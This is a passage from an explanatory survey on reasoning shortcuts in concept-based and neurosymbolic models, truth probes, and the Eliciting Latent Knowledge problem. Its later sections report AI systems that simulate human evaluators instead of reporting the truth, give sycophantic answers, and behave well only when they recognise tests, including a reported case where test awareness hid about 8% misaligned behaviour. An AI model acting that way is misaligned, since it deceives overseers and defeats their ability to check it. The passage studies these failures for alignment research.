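The lamp count generalises. Let g be the true concept values in a picture, α(g) the values that the extractor outputs, and β the rule. The number of shortcuts is

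Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1, summed over every α the extractor can learn

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 excludes the intended extractor. The formula assumes that a picture determines its true concepts and that those concepts determine the answer. It counts only deterministic shortcuts, in which the extractor always gives the same output for the same true concepts.

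If the extractor is unrestricted and the data contain every combination of concepts, each answer that follows from M combinations multiplies the number of extractors that always lead to the right answer by M^M. For the lamps, this gives 2² × 2² = 16. In a simple driving task with concepts for pedestrians, red lights and green lights, one of the eight combinations means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". This gives 1¹ × 7⁷ = 823,543 extractors that always lead to the right action, and all but one are shortcuts.

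The formula shows that developers can reduce the number of shortcuts by changing the rule or the training data. If the rule is 2A + B, each combination of A and B gives a different answer, so there are no shortcuts, whereas A OR B has 3³ − 1 = 26. The survey by Marconato and colleagues describes a hypothetical model that reads handwritten digits one at a time and learns from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data removes every shortcut, because the first new sum fixes the value of 5, which fixes 4 and 3, and 3 then fixes 2.

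Developers can also change the training objective, for example by penalising wrong concepts, or the architecture, as with the cropped lamps.

Researchers can look for shortcuts before training a model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program called countrss, which turns the conditions into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. In practice, the program needs the objects to be read separately, because otherwise the formula becomes far too large. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents a search that checks whether any shortcut exists and a repair procedure that adds constraints until no shortcuts remain.

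Many shortcuts are variants of one another. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) describes a framework that groups two shortcuts together if a relabelling that respects the rules turns one into the other, so developers can treat them as a single failure.

### When right answers do guarantee right concepts

Even when the count is zero, an extractor could still spread its probability over several combinations. The main theorem therefore also requires extremality, which means that spreading probability over combinations with different answers never makes the model more confident in its answer. If both conditions hold, every model that fits the answers perfectly has learned the intended concepts. Models that add up the probabilities of all the combinations leading to an answer satisfy extremality, but some other designs don't.

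The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. The survey also describes a guarantee for limited data, which applies when the same network processes each of k objects separately. This guarantee requires the rule to give a different answer for each value that all the objects could share. With two digits, addition meets this requirement because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, but XOR does not because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0.

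When a rule passes, the concept error is at most roughly the k-th root of the answer error, up to a constant. With two objects (k = 2), an answer error of 1% allows a concept error of around 10%. The bound is this loose because a wrong answer is guaranteed only when the model makes the same misreading in every position, which is rarer than a single misreading. The guarantee also requires the data to include pictures where this can happen, as the two-sum example shows.

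### Models that also learn their rule

Ordinary concept bottleneck models learn both the concepts and the rule that maps them to an answer. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to these models. Without concept labels, somebody has to work out afterwards what each learned concept tracks, so the concepts' order and coding don't matter. A model has the intended semantics if each learned concept matches one real concept, possibly reordered or inverted, and the learned rule undoes these changes. Any other model that fits the training answers perfectly is a joint reasoning shortcut.

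By this definition, inverting both lamps is no longer an error. But there are far more possible shortcuts, because the rule can now change to fit the concepts. If the extractor sees both lamps together, 168 pairs of extractor and rule get every answer right. Eight have the intended semantics, which leaves 160 joint shortcuts, compared with 15 when the rule is fixed. For a task with a small range of handwritten digits, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones. The theorem also applies here, so a perfect fit guarantees the intended semantics if extremality holds and there are no deterministic joint shortcuts.

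Their experiments agree with the theory. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases the model finds, and is 1 for a perfect model. Adding two digits has no joint shortcuts when the network reads the digits separately. A concept bottleneck trained on this task without concept labels scored 0.98 on the answers and 0.99 on the concepts. When the task was to say whether the sum was odd or even, the same design scored 0.90 on the answers but only 0.09 on the concepts. A model given the correct odd–even rule scored 0.99 on the answers and 0.43 on the concepts.

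A model may learn the wrong rule even when all the concepts are labelled. In a second experiment, the training data included every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit these data by coding each digit as 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtracting the second code from the first. This gives the right answer for all the training pairs, but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. The table shows the F1 scores for the answers.

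| What the model learned from | Kinds of pair seen in training | Unseen kind |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Answers, and practice applying the rule to true concepts | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Answers and all concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All of these | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even in the last row, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on the unseen kind when the researchers gave it the true digits. So a concept bottleneck can have accurate concepts and still combine them in a way that works only on familiar cases.

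### What pictures alone cannot settle

Unsupervised disentanglement means getting a network to discover, without labels, the separate properties that vary in its pictures. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is impossible in general.

Their theorem concerns d > 1 factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) that are statistically independent and have a probability density, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). For such factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere.

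For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent draws from the standard bell curve. Then so are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Suppose z₁ controls the brightness of a lamp and z₂ its height. The two mixed quantities could describe exactly the same collection of pictures, so no one could tell from the pictures which pair is the real one, and a method that separates the quantities in one pair must mix those in the other.

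Each assumption limits where the result applies. The factors must be independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. The factors must also have a density, which on-or-off concepts don't have. The learner sees only pictures, with no answers or rules. The theorem covers arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that it holds even with infinite data, but that real data may have structure that leads some methods to the right solution.

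To see whether this happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels.

### How often training finds a shortcut

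Marconato and colleagues tested how often training finds shortcuts instead of the intended concepts. They trained three kinds of neurosymbolic model on two tasks, computing the XOR of three bits and adding two handwritten digits, with data that contained every combination. For each kind of model and task, they collected 30 runs that fitted the answers almost perfectly. All the XOR runs had learned shortcuts, as had 83% to 100% of the addition runs, depending on the model.

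None of the runs learned a shortcut when the models read each bit or digit separately. Inverting every concept, which works for two lamps, fails for three bits because flipping three bits changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

Reading each digit separately was not enough for models to learn the right concepts when the training data left out some pairs of digits. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the models learned to add digits from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports 49 shortcuts in this task, even if the model reads each digit separately. The three kinds of model scored 85% to 99% on the answers but less than 1% on the concepts.

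Combining some concept labels with reconstruction and a penalty for using only a few concept values raised the concept scores to 96% and 99% for two of the models, but only to 47% for the third. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the third model did worse because it predicts its answers with a separate network layer, which gives it more freedom. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) also conclude that how designers connect the rule to the network is critical.

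The driving test used BDD-OIA, a set of about 22,500 frames filmed from cars. The model had to choose among four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) on the basis of 21 concepts. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog, a neurosymbolic system that guarantees that its outputs obey the traffic rules it is given. These are the F1 scores:

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
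| Answers only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Answers, with a penalty for using few concept values | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| Answers and concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| Answers, concept labels and the penalty | 68.3% | 61.7% |

Without concept labels, the model often gave the same concept values to all scenes that called for the same action. Labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by three. A developer who chose the model with the best action score would therefore reject both models with better concepts.

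Shortcuts don't explain all the concept errors, because a model trained on the concept labels alone scored only 60.3% on the concepts. Some labels were also wrong. In many scenes that called for a left turn, annotators had marked the necessary concepts as absent.

### What each remedy guarantees and costs

The table shows how many extractors, including the intended one, still fit in the lamp example after each of the main remedies.

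| Remedy | Lamps read together | Lamps read separately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 |
| One concept label | 8 | 1 |
| A concept label for every combination | 1 | 1 |
| Second task, A AND B | 4 | 1 |
| Reconstructing the picture | 4 | 2 |
| Expressing uncertainty about concepts | 16 | 2 |

Concept labels give the strongest guarantee, but an unrestricted extractor needs them for every combination of concepts. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there could be up to 2²¹ combinations, or about two million, although the traffic rules exclude some. Reading each object separately reduces the number of labels needed, because a label for one object then applies in every combination. *Right for the Right Reasons* instead ties each concept to a few labelled examples (prototypes). According to the survey, one labelled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if the concepts form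 separate clusters inside the network. Neither full labels nor prototypes prevented every shortcut on the driving task.

**Training on several tasks** rules out any extractor that fails on one of them, so the choice of tasks matters. In the example with two sums, a model that also learns the products (20 and 6) can still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 and get every answer right, so Marconato and colleagues are mistaken in stating that the products leave only the intended reading. Asking which digit is larger would expose the swap. In the 2023 experiments, models that learned both sums and products from three pairs of digits scored at least 98% on the concepts, compared with 0% for sums alone. Each extra task needs its own labelled answers, and nobody has an efficient general method for choosing tasks that remove all the shortcuts.

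**Separate processing** needs no extra labels and greatly reduces the number of possible extractors. But it works only if the picture contains separate objects that can be located. In a street scene, locating them requires hand-drawn boxes or an object detector, which makes mistakes. Separate processing also can't separate two properties of the same object, such as its shape and colour.

**Reconstruction** trains a second network to redraw the picture from the concepts and some extra variables for style. If style and concepts stay separate, different combinations of concepts must get different outputs, so the extractor can't merge them. It can still swap or invert them, which is why both possibilities remain when the lamps are read separately. Redrawing a whole street is harder than redrawing a digit. In the experiments with learned rules, reconstruction did not improve the concepts.

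**Expressing uncertainty** does not remove shortcuts, but it can show people which concepts to distrust. In the lamp example, a model that reads the lamps separately cannot distinguish the intended concepts from the inverted ones. For a picture with only the left lamp on, it should therefore give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. Most extractors can't represent this distribution because they treat the concepts as independent. If each lamp has a 0.5 chance of being on, all four combinations get 0.25, so half the probability falls on combinations that give the wrong answer.

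*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) addresses this by training several extractors and encouraging them to learn different shortcuts. Each extractor gets the answers right, so their average does too, but they label the ambiguous concepts differently. In the driving example, one extractor might label every pedestrian as a red light and another might label every red light as a pedestrian, while both recognise green lights. The average would then be uncertain only about pedestrians and red lights.

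Five to ten extractors are enough in practice, according to the survey, but training them takes correspondingly more computation. The method also isn't guaranteed to find every shortcut, and if all the extractors make the same mistake, the model will be confidently wrong. The method may be most useful for deciding which concepts people should label. In experiments that the survey describes, asking for labels where the extractors disagreed fixed the concepts with fewer labels than asking where a single model was uncertain.

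If the extractor has only swapped or inverted its concepts, people can compare its outputs with a few labelled pictures and rename the concepts. Renaming doesn't work if the extractor has merged several concepts into one, because the information that distinguished them is gone.

### Labels from foundation models

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, such as images and captions from the web. Developers can use one to label concepts, which is much cheaper than paying people to do it. According to the survey, such models should have learned to distinguish many simple properties, such as colours and shapes, because matching images to captions requires it.

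*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares bottleneck models trained on machine labels with one trained on human labels. On a set of celebrity photographs, all the models scored above 95% on their final answers, but none of those trained on machine labels had a concept AUC above 50%. On bird photographs, most of the models trained on machine labels scored at least 60% on their final answers, not far below the 69% of the model trained on human labels. Their concepts were again poor, except in one model with a concept AUC of 79%.

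The researchers suggest that a long list of concepts can contain enough information to predict the answer even if the individual concepts mean little, as with Mahinpei and colleagues' random divisions of digit images. Accurate answers are therefore no evidence that the machine-made labels were right.

Wrong labels can also do more harm than missing ones. If the network reads each lamp separately, one correct label selects the intended concepts, but one incorrect label conflicts with them and perfectly fits the inverted concepts. Developers who use a foundation model's labels therefore need people to check a sample of them, especially for concepts that the rule does not determine.

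## Tracking the world rather than people's labels

People can check a label only if they know the right answer. Anyone can see which of two lamps is on, but developers also want models to track things that are hard to check, such as whether a long program is correct or whether a surprising statement is true. A variable trained on people's labels might track the fact itself or what people would say about it. To tell these apart, we first need an account of what makes an internal variable represent one thing rather than another.

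### What makes a mistake possible

The simplest account, that a state represents whatever causes it, would make error impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates this with Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If her "cat" state represents whatever causes it, then it means "cat or small fox", and she is right.

Correlation has the same problem in a network. In the pasted bird pictures, a variable that detects water usually agrees with the label "waterbird". When it responds to a sparrow beside a lake, the response could be described as a false detection of a waterbird or a correct detection of water. Knowing how the rest of the network uses the variable helps, but it doesn't settle which description is right, since the network may use the variable in the same way for every picture.

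Many philosophers therefore add a third ingredient, function. A thing can have a function without performing it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can't secrete any. Likewise, a variable with the function of tracking waterbirds would misrepresent the sparrow. On the most common view, a thing's function is whatever natural selection or learning preserved it for.

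Fred Dretske based his account of representation on indication. A state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, under normal background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. A state can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold, so indication alone can't explain error. Dretske therefore proposed in 1986 that a representation is a state with the *function* of indicating something.

He tested this idea on ocean bacteria that avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them point towards magnetic north, which leads the bacteria down into the oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. The magnets seem to have failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured both functions, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field.

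Dretske answered that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer cues could be what it represents instead. Philosophers disagree about whether this works, and it seems to imply that innate senses can never be wrong.

On Ruth Millikan's account, a producer sends a representation to a consumer, and the representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that made it successful in the past. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the splash means "danger here, now", even if many splashes are false alarms. A frog's signal for a small, dark, moving object means "food", because snapping at such objects helped frogs in the past when the objects were food. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies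 the same analysis to monkeys' alarm calls.

Millikan's account picks out distant things more easily than Dretske's, but it can give strange results. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures that acquire a mutation for seeing red. They like red, so they climb a hill each morning to look at it. This happens to keep them away from predators in the valley, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account, the new state means "no predators here", although it seems to be about red.

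Both accounts can apply to a neural network. Its earlier layers produce activations, its later layers consume them, and training preserves whatever reduces the loss. But if training rewards agreement with people's labels, and the labels are all correct, then tracking the truth and tracking the labels would have reduced the loss equally well, so the variable's function is as unclear as that of the bacteria's magnets.

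### What a truth probe has to show

A truth probe is trained to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Most truth probes are linear, and a linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria for deciding whether activations represent a property:

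1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property, which a probe can detect.
2. **Use.** The later layers use this information to perform the task. If researchers remove it and leave the activations otherwise unchanged, performance should drop.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can get the property wrong, and this helps to explain the model's errors.

Harding's example of the third is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. Perhaps the model has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the activations to represent a noun corrected the judgement, that would support this explanation. A similar test for truth would be to find a statement that the model wrongly treats as true, move the statement's activations to the "false" side of the probe, and see whether the model's answers improve.

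Philosophers disagree about whether the third criterion is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for truth, because anything that assigns truth values can assign them incorrectly.

The use criterion is harder to apply to representations of truth than to representations of grammar. After the word "People", a language model should predict "are", and editing its activations from plural to singular should make it predict "is". The expected effect of editing a representation of truth depends on what the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accurate beliefs help a model deceive people as well as inform them.

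Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, which a model can meet to varying degrees. The table shows how each applies to a truth probe, and whether a probe that instead tracks what most people believe could also meet it.

| Requirement | Test for a truth probe | How a probe for common beliefs could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is right about settled facts | Most people are right about settled facts |
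| Coherence | It gives a statement and its negation opposite scores, and a paraphrase the same score | People who accept a statement usually reject its negation |
| Uniformity | The same method works for cities, numbers and other subjects | People have beliefs about all of these |
| Use | The model relies on it when choosing its output | Knowing what people believe helps to predict what they write |

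Herrmann and Levinstein make this point about accuracy and coherence, and it also applies to the other two. Test questions need uncontroversial answers, so "true" and "true and believed by most Westerners" will usually apply to the same answers.

Much simpler confusions have also occurred. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes that were highly accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". The original training statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had also trained the probes on other negated sentences.

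An advantage of coherence is that we can check it without knowing the answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent probe should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. Contrast-Consistent Search uses this idea to find a truth direction without labels. It looks for a direction in which the probabilities of each statement and its negation add up to about 1. But many other properties meet this condition, including truth in some fictional world.

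### The diamond in the vault

Negations are easy to add to a test, but examples that separate what is true from what a careful human judge would believe are much harder to find. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this problem central to their research on AI alignment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor works out what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

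Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the theft. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal computation, but they can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer.

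Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each position in space, the translator looks for the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted video and actions.

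| What happens | Diamond in the vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera clumsily, and the judge notices | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera undetectably | No | No | Yes |

More labels for the first three cases don't help. Suppose people label N examples and get k of them wrong. The human simulator reproduces every label, so it has no measured errors, while a perfect direct translator has k. The two reporters tie if k is zero, however large N is, and training favours the simulator otherwise. This is like a reasoning shortcut, except that here people can't label the cases that would expose it.

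Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels. In the first, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks only three others and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer will contradict the operator's label. But a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough judge who checks all hundred. That reporter would match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

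The second proposal is to use AI assistants to teach the judges more science. Christiano and colleagues object that training might give the predictor knowledge that would take far more resources to discover in a form people can understand. For example, a network that can explain why proteins fold as they do might take many more resources to train than one that only predicts how they fold.

The third is to search for the changes to the judges' own model of the world that would most improve their predictions. The best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "thief", in which case the judges couldn't use it to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

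They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they found a single plausible way it could fail. Their examples therefore don't show that training will usually produce a human simulator. They even find it plausible at first sight that direct translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer. They also discuss training penalties that would favour the translator, but argue that these are insufficient.

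### Why perfect feedback is not enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into a theorem. They distinguish truthful answers, which match the facts, from honest ones, which report what the system considers most probable. Let Y be the quantity in question and o what the system observes. Then the answer y is honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other answer y′,

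where P stands for the system's own probabilities. If a weather model gives sunshine a probability of 0.7 and answers "sunny", it is honest even if the day turns out cloudy. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed system is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to get honest ones.

In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A model trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. The two predictions agree on the training data and differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the difficulty arises outside training.

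Friedl and colleagues prove that, in this situation, every system that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

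The second result shows only that honesty is not guaranteed, which is weaker than the "impossibility" in the title. It gives no probability of failure, and it doesn't apply to methods that favour honest systems in some other way, such as by examining their internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. But a truth probe trained on people's labels is itself a kind of reporter, so the same ambiguity can arise.

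Their proof also assumes that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. They leave open what would count as an honest answer if a question refers to something that has no counterpart in the system's model.

### Caring about ghosts

In his essay *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, and not about the light that reaches their eyes. These are latent variables, parts of a person's model of the world that the person doesn't observe directly. Someone choosing an action tries to maximise the expected value of u(X), where X is the set of latent variables and u is how much the person values each outcome.

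People want others to be happy, not merely to seem happy. Suppose an AI system learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. People rank a world low if they see mass graves in the news, but they don't notice killings that leave no trace in the pictures, so the system may learn that people prefer massacres to go unreported.

A system that aims for the real state of the world can still miss things people care about. For example, some people care about the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to that variable, and an accurate model won't contain it. Wentworth describes a dilemma in which the system's predictions may be wrong if it uses the person's model, but what the person cares about may be undefined if it uses its own.

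A concept's target is harder to define when people have a concept of something that doesn't exist. The human concept of "hooked bill" nearly matches the thing in the world, but "ghost" exists only as a human concept, so a model that matched it faithfully would copy a mistake.

A commenter on the essay suggests that people already have experience with such cases, since they often discover that something they valued isn't part of the real world. An AI system could learn how people would, on reflection, want to revise their concepts, and revise its own in the same way. The history of science is somewhat encouraging. Rane and colleagues note that people kept the word "atom", which comes from a Greek word for "indivisible", after they learned that atoms have parts. Their other example is less encouraging, because followers of Aristotle and Newton both used the word "motion", but their theories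 explained such different things that the two groups could hardly have discussed it usefully.

### Whether capable learners share our concepts

An optimistic reply to these concerns is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that many everyday concepts correspond to real patterns in the world, and that any sufficiently capable learner will find them. Wentworth's example is "tree". The same pattern occurs in many places, and examining one tree tells you something about others. An alien or a machine with a very different model of the world could notice this too, because the pattern is useful for making predictions.

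The strongest version of the argument is that a learner can't store every detail of the world, so it has to keep the summaries that support the most predictions. If people and machines learn about the same world, they should keep many of the same summaries. A machine would then have something close to our concept of a diamond among its own variables, and the direct translator could report it with a short rule. The human simulator would have to reproduce a person's reasoning, which seems more complicated. Training that favours simple solutions might then produce an honest reporter without any special effort.

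Some evidence supports convergence. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), language models' internal spaces increasingly resemble those of vision models as the language models grow, even though language models learn from text and vision models from images. But people wrote the text and took most of the pictures, so the resemblance could partly reflect what people find worth recording.

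Rane and colleagues add that similar internal geometry doesn't guarantee that a model uses human concepts the way humans do. There is also evidence that learners find useful patterns that people lack. The image classifiers trained on deliberately mislabelled pictures learned from changes that people couldn't see. The Go program AlphaGo won with a move that its opponent said no human would have made.

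The hypothesis is therefore most convincing for solid, everyday objects, and Wentworth claims only that *some* of our latent variables correspond to structures in the world. The diamond example raises a further difficulty, because what people believe is also a real and useful pattern, especially for a model that learns by predicting human writing. A capable language model would probably converge on both "true" and "what people think is true". Convergence would make it more likely that the right variable exists, but someone would still have to work out which of the two a probe had found.

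### Truth probes outside their training data

Researchers usually report a truth probe's performance as an AUC. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

Newer results on negation are better than the early ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes carried over to negated statements on six topics. The probes failed on all six for Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, but succeeded on all six for the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This fits the idea that more capable models have more consistent representations of truth. But the test counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a very low standard.

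Whether a probe tracks truth also depends on the layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts, and they were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of those facts, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they got almost every statement backwards. A probe that detected whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would make the same mistakes, because it would ignore the word "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A high score on familiar statements was therefore not enough to identify the layers with a usable truth direction.

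Probes also transfer poorly between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of tasks had truth directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were close. It concludes that there is no universal truth direction.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, dispute that inference. The activations in their main model have 8,192 dimensions, but vary appreciably in fewer than 100 of them. Two probes can differ greatly in the other dimensions without ever disagreeing about a statement. They therefore compare the weight lists a and b with a modified cosine,

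aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ records how the activations vary and vary together in the test data. This measure accounted for 98% of the differences in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. So a large ordinary angle is weak evidence that two tasks have separate truth directions, although the failures to transfer are real.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They then tested two kinds of lying in which the truth differs from what somebody wants to hear.

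In the first case, they asked a model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a made-up biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as sycophantic lying. In the second case, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted *true* statements as lies, because these went against the instruction.

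The probes had an AUC of about 0.55 on both, barely better than chance. The second result is open to interpretation, because a true statement made while pretending to be dishonest is a lie only in an unusual sense. A probe that tracked literal truth should score close to 0 on that test, and one that tracked obedience to the instruction should score close to 1. A score of 0.55 suggests these probes tracked neither consistently. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Long and others in which probes tracked the answer a model had been told to give rather than the facts.

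The sycophancy result is more worrying, and it seems to be partly a product of training. The final stages of training, which turn a language model into a chat assistant, may make this kind of dishonesty harder to detect with a general truth probe. Before those stages, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth detected sycophancy with an AUC of 0.74 in two Llama models. Afterwards, the AUC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one.

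A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on each, so a general truth direction exists in the activations. But the model may not use it. When Ying and colleagues shifted a smaller model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the ratio of the probability of correct answers to that of incorrect ones rose by about 5% on average. Shifting them along the general direction lowered the ratio by about 7%. The direction that best meets Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement therefore does poorly on their use requirement. However, both effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions.

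Training on more varied data is the most dependable improvement so far. Ying and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. They warn that new kinds of deception may go undetected by even broadly trained probes. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) calls transfer between datasets an open challenge and cites evidence that paraphrases and typing errors can disrupt truth probes. Researchers still disagree about whether more complex probes do better than linear ones.

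None of these tests covers the undetectable theft, because the researchers could label every example. The sycophancy data come closest. Ying and colleagues labelled an answer as a lie if it differed from the one the model gave before it heard the user's opinion, so the label didn't depend on anyone knowing the right answer. This could be useful for questions that people can't judge, but it assumes that the model's first answer is honest. If the model already answers with what its evaluators would believe, departures from that belief will be labelled as lies, and a probe trained on these labels will learn to detect those departures.

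## What reading a model's internals can show about its alignment

A truth probe tests for a single property, while behavioural alignment is a broader question of what goal a model pursues and whether it will still pursue that goal when nobody is checking.

### The same behaviour from different aims

In CoinRun, testers could tell whether the agent was after the coin or just running to the end of the level because they could move the coin. Sometimes nobody can do the equivalent, either because nobody has thought of the right test or because the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Amodei, Sengupta and colleagues, and Orgad and colleagues all think people need interpretability in such cases. Their argument comes down to this:

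1. Alignment depends on what a model is aiming for, because its aim affects what it does in situations that nobody has tried.
2. Different aims can produce the same behaviour in every test that people have run.
3. Passing those tests therefore can't show which aim the model has.
4. Models with different aims must differ somewhere in their computation, or they would behave the same everywhere.
5. Someone who could read the computation could therefore tell them apart.

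Passing behavioural tests can be strong evidence that a model has no harmful aim, but only if a model with such an aim would fail to recognise some of the tests. Suppose one model in ten has a harmful aim and hides it whenever it recognises a test. If such a model recognises every test, the probability of a harmful aim is still 10% after 50 passes. If it fails to recognise one test in 20 and misbehaves each time, it has only a 7.7% chance of passing 50 independent tests, and the probability of a harmful aim after 50 passes falls below 1%.

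Current models are often good at noticing when they are being tested. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) give an example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers then subtracted a steering vector, a direction in activation space, that represented awareness of being evaluated. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

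Nanda and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether such a change comes from suppressing the awareness or from side effects of the intervention. But if the 8% is even roughly right, the 0% mostly measured how well the model recognised tests.

The argument is convincing about the limits of behavioural evidence, but it doesn't show that reading a model's internals would be any better. Reading internals would be better only if people could read enough of the model and if finding nothing bad were good evidence that nothing bad is there.

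### What models leave out of their written reasoning

The easiest thing to read is the chain of thought, the text that many language models write before they answer. It is often informative because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results to use them later. The text can leave out short inferences, because the model can make those inside the network.

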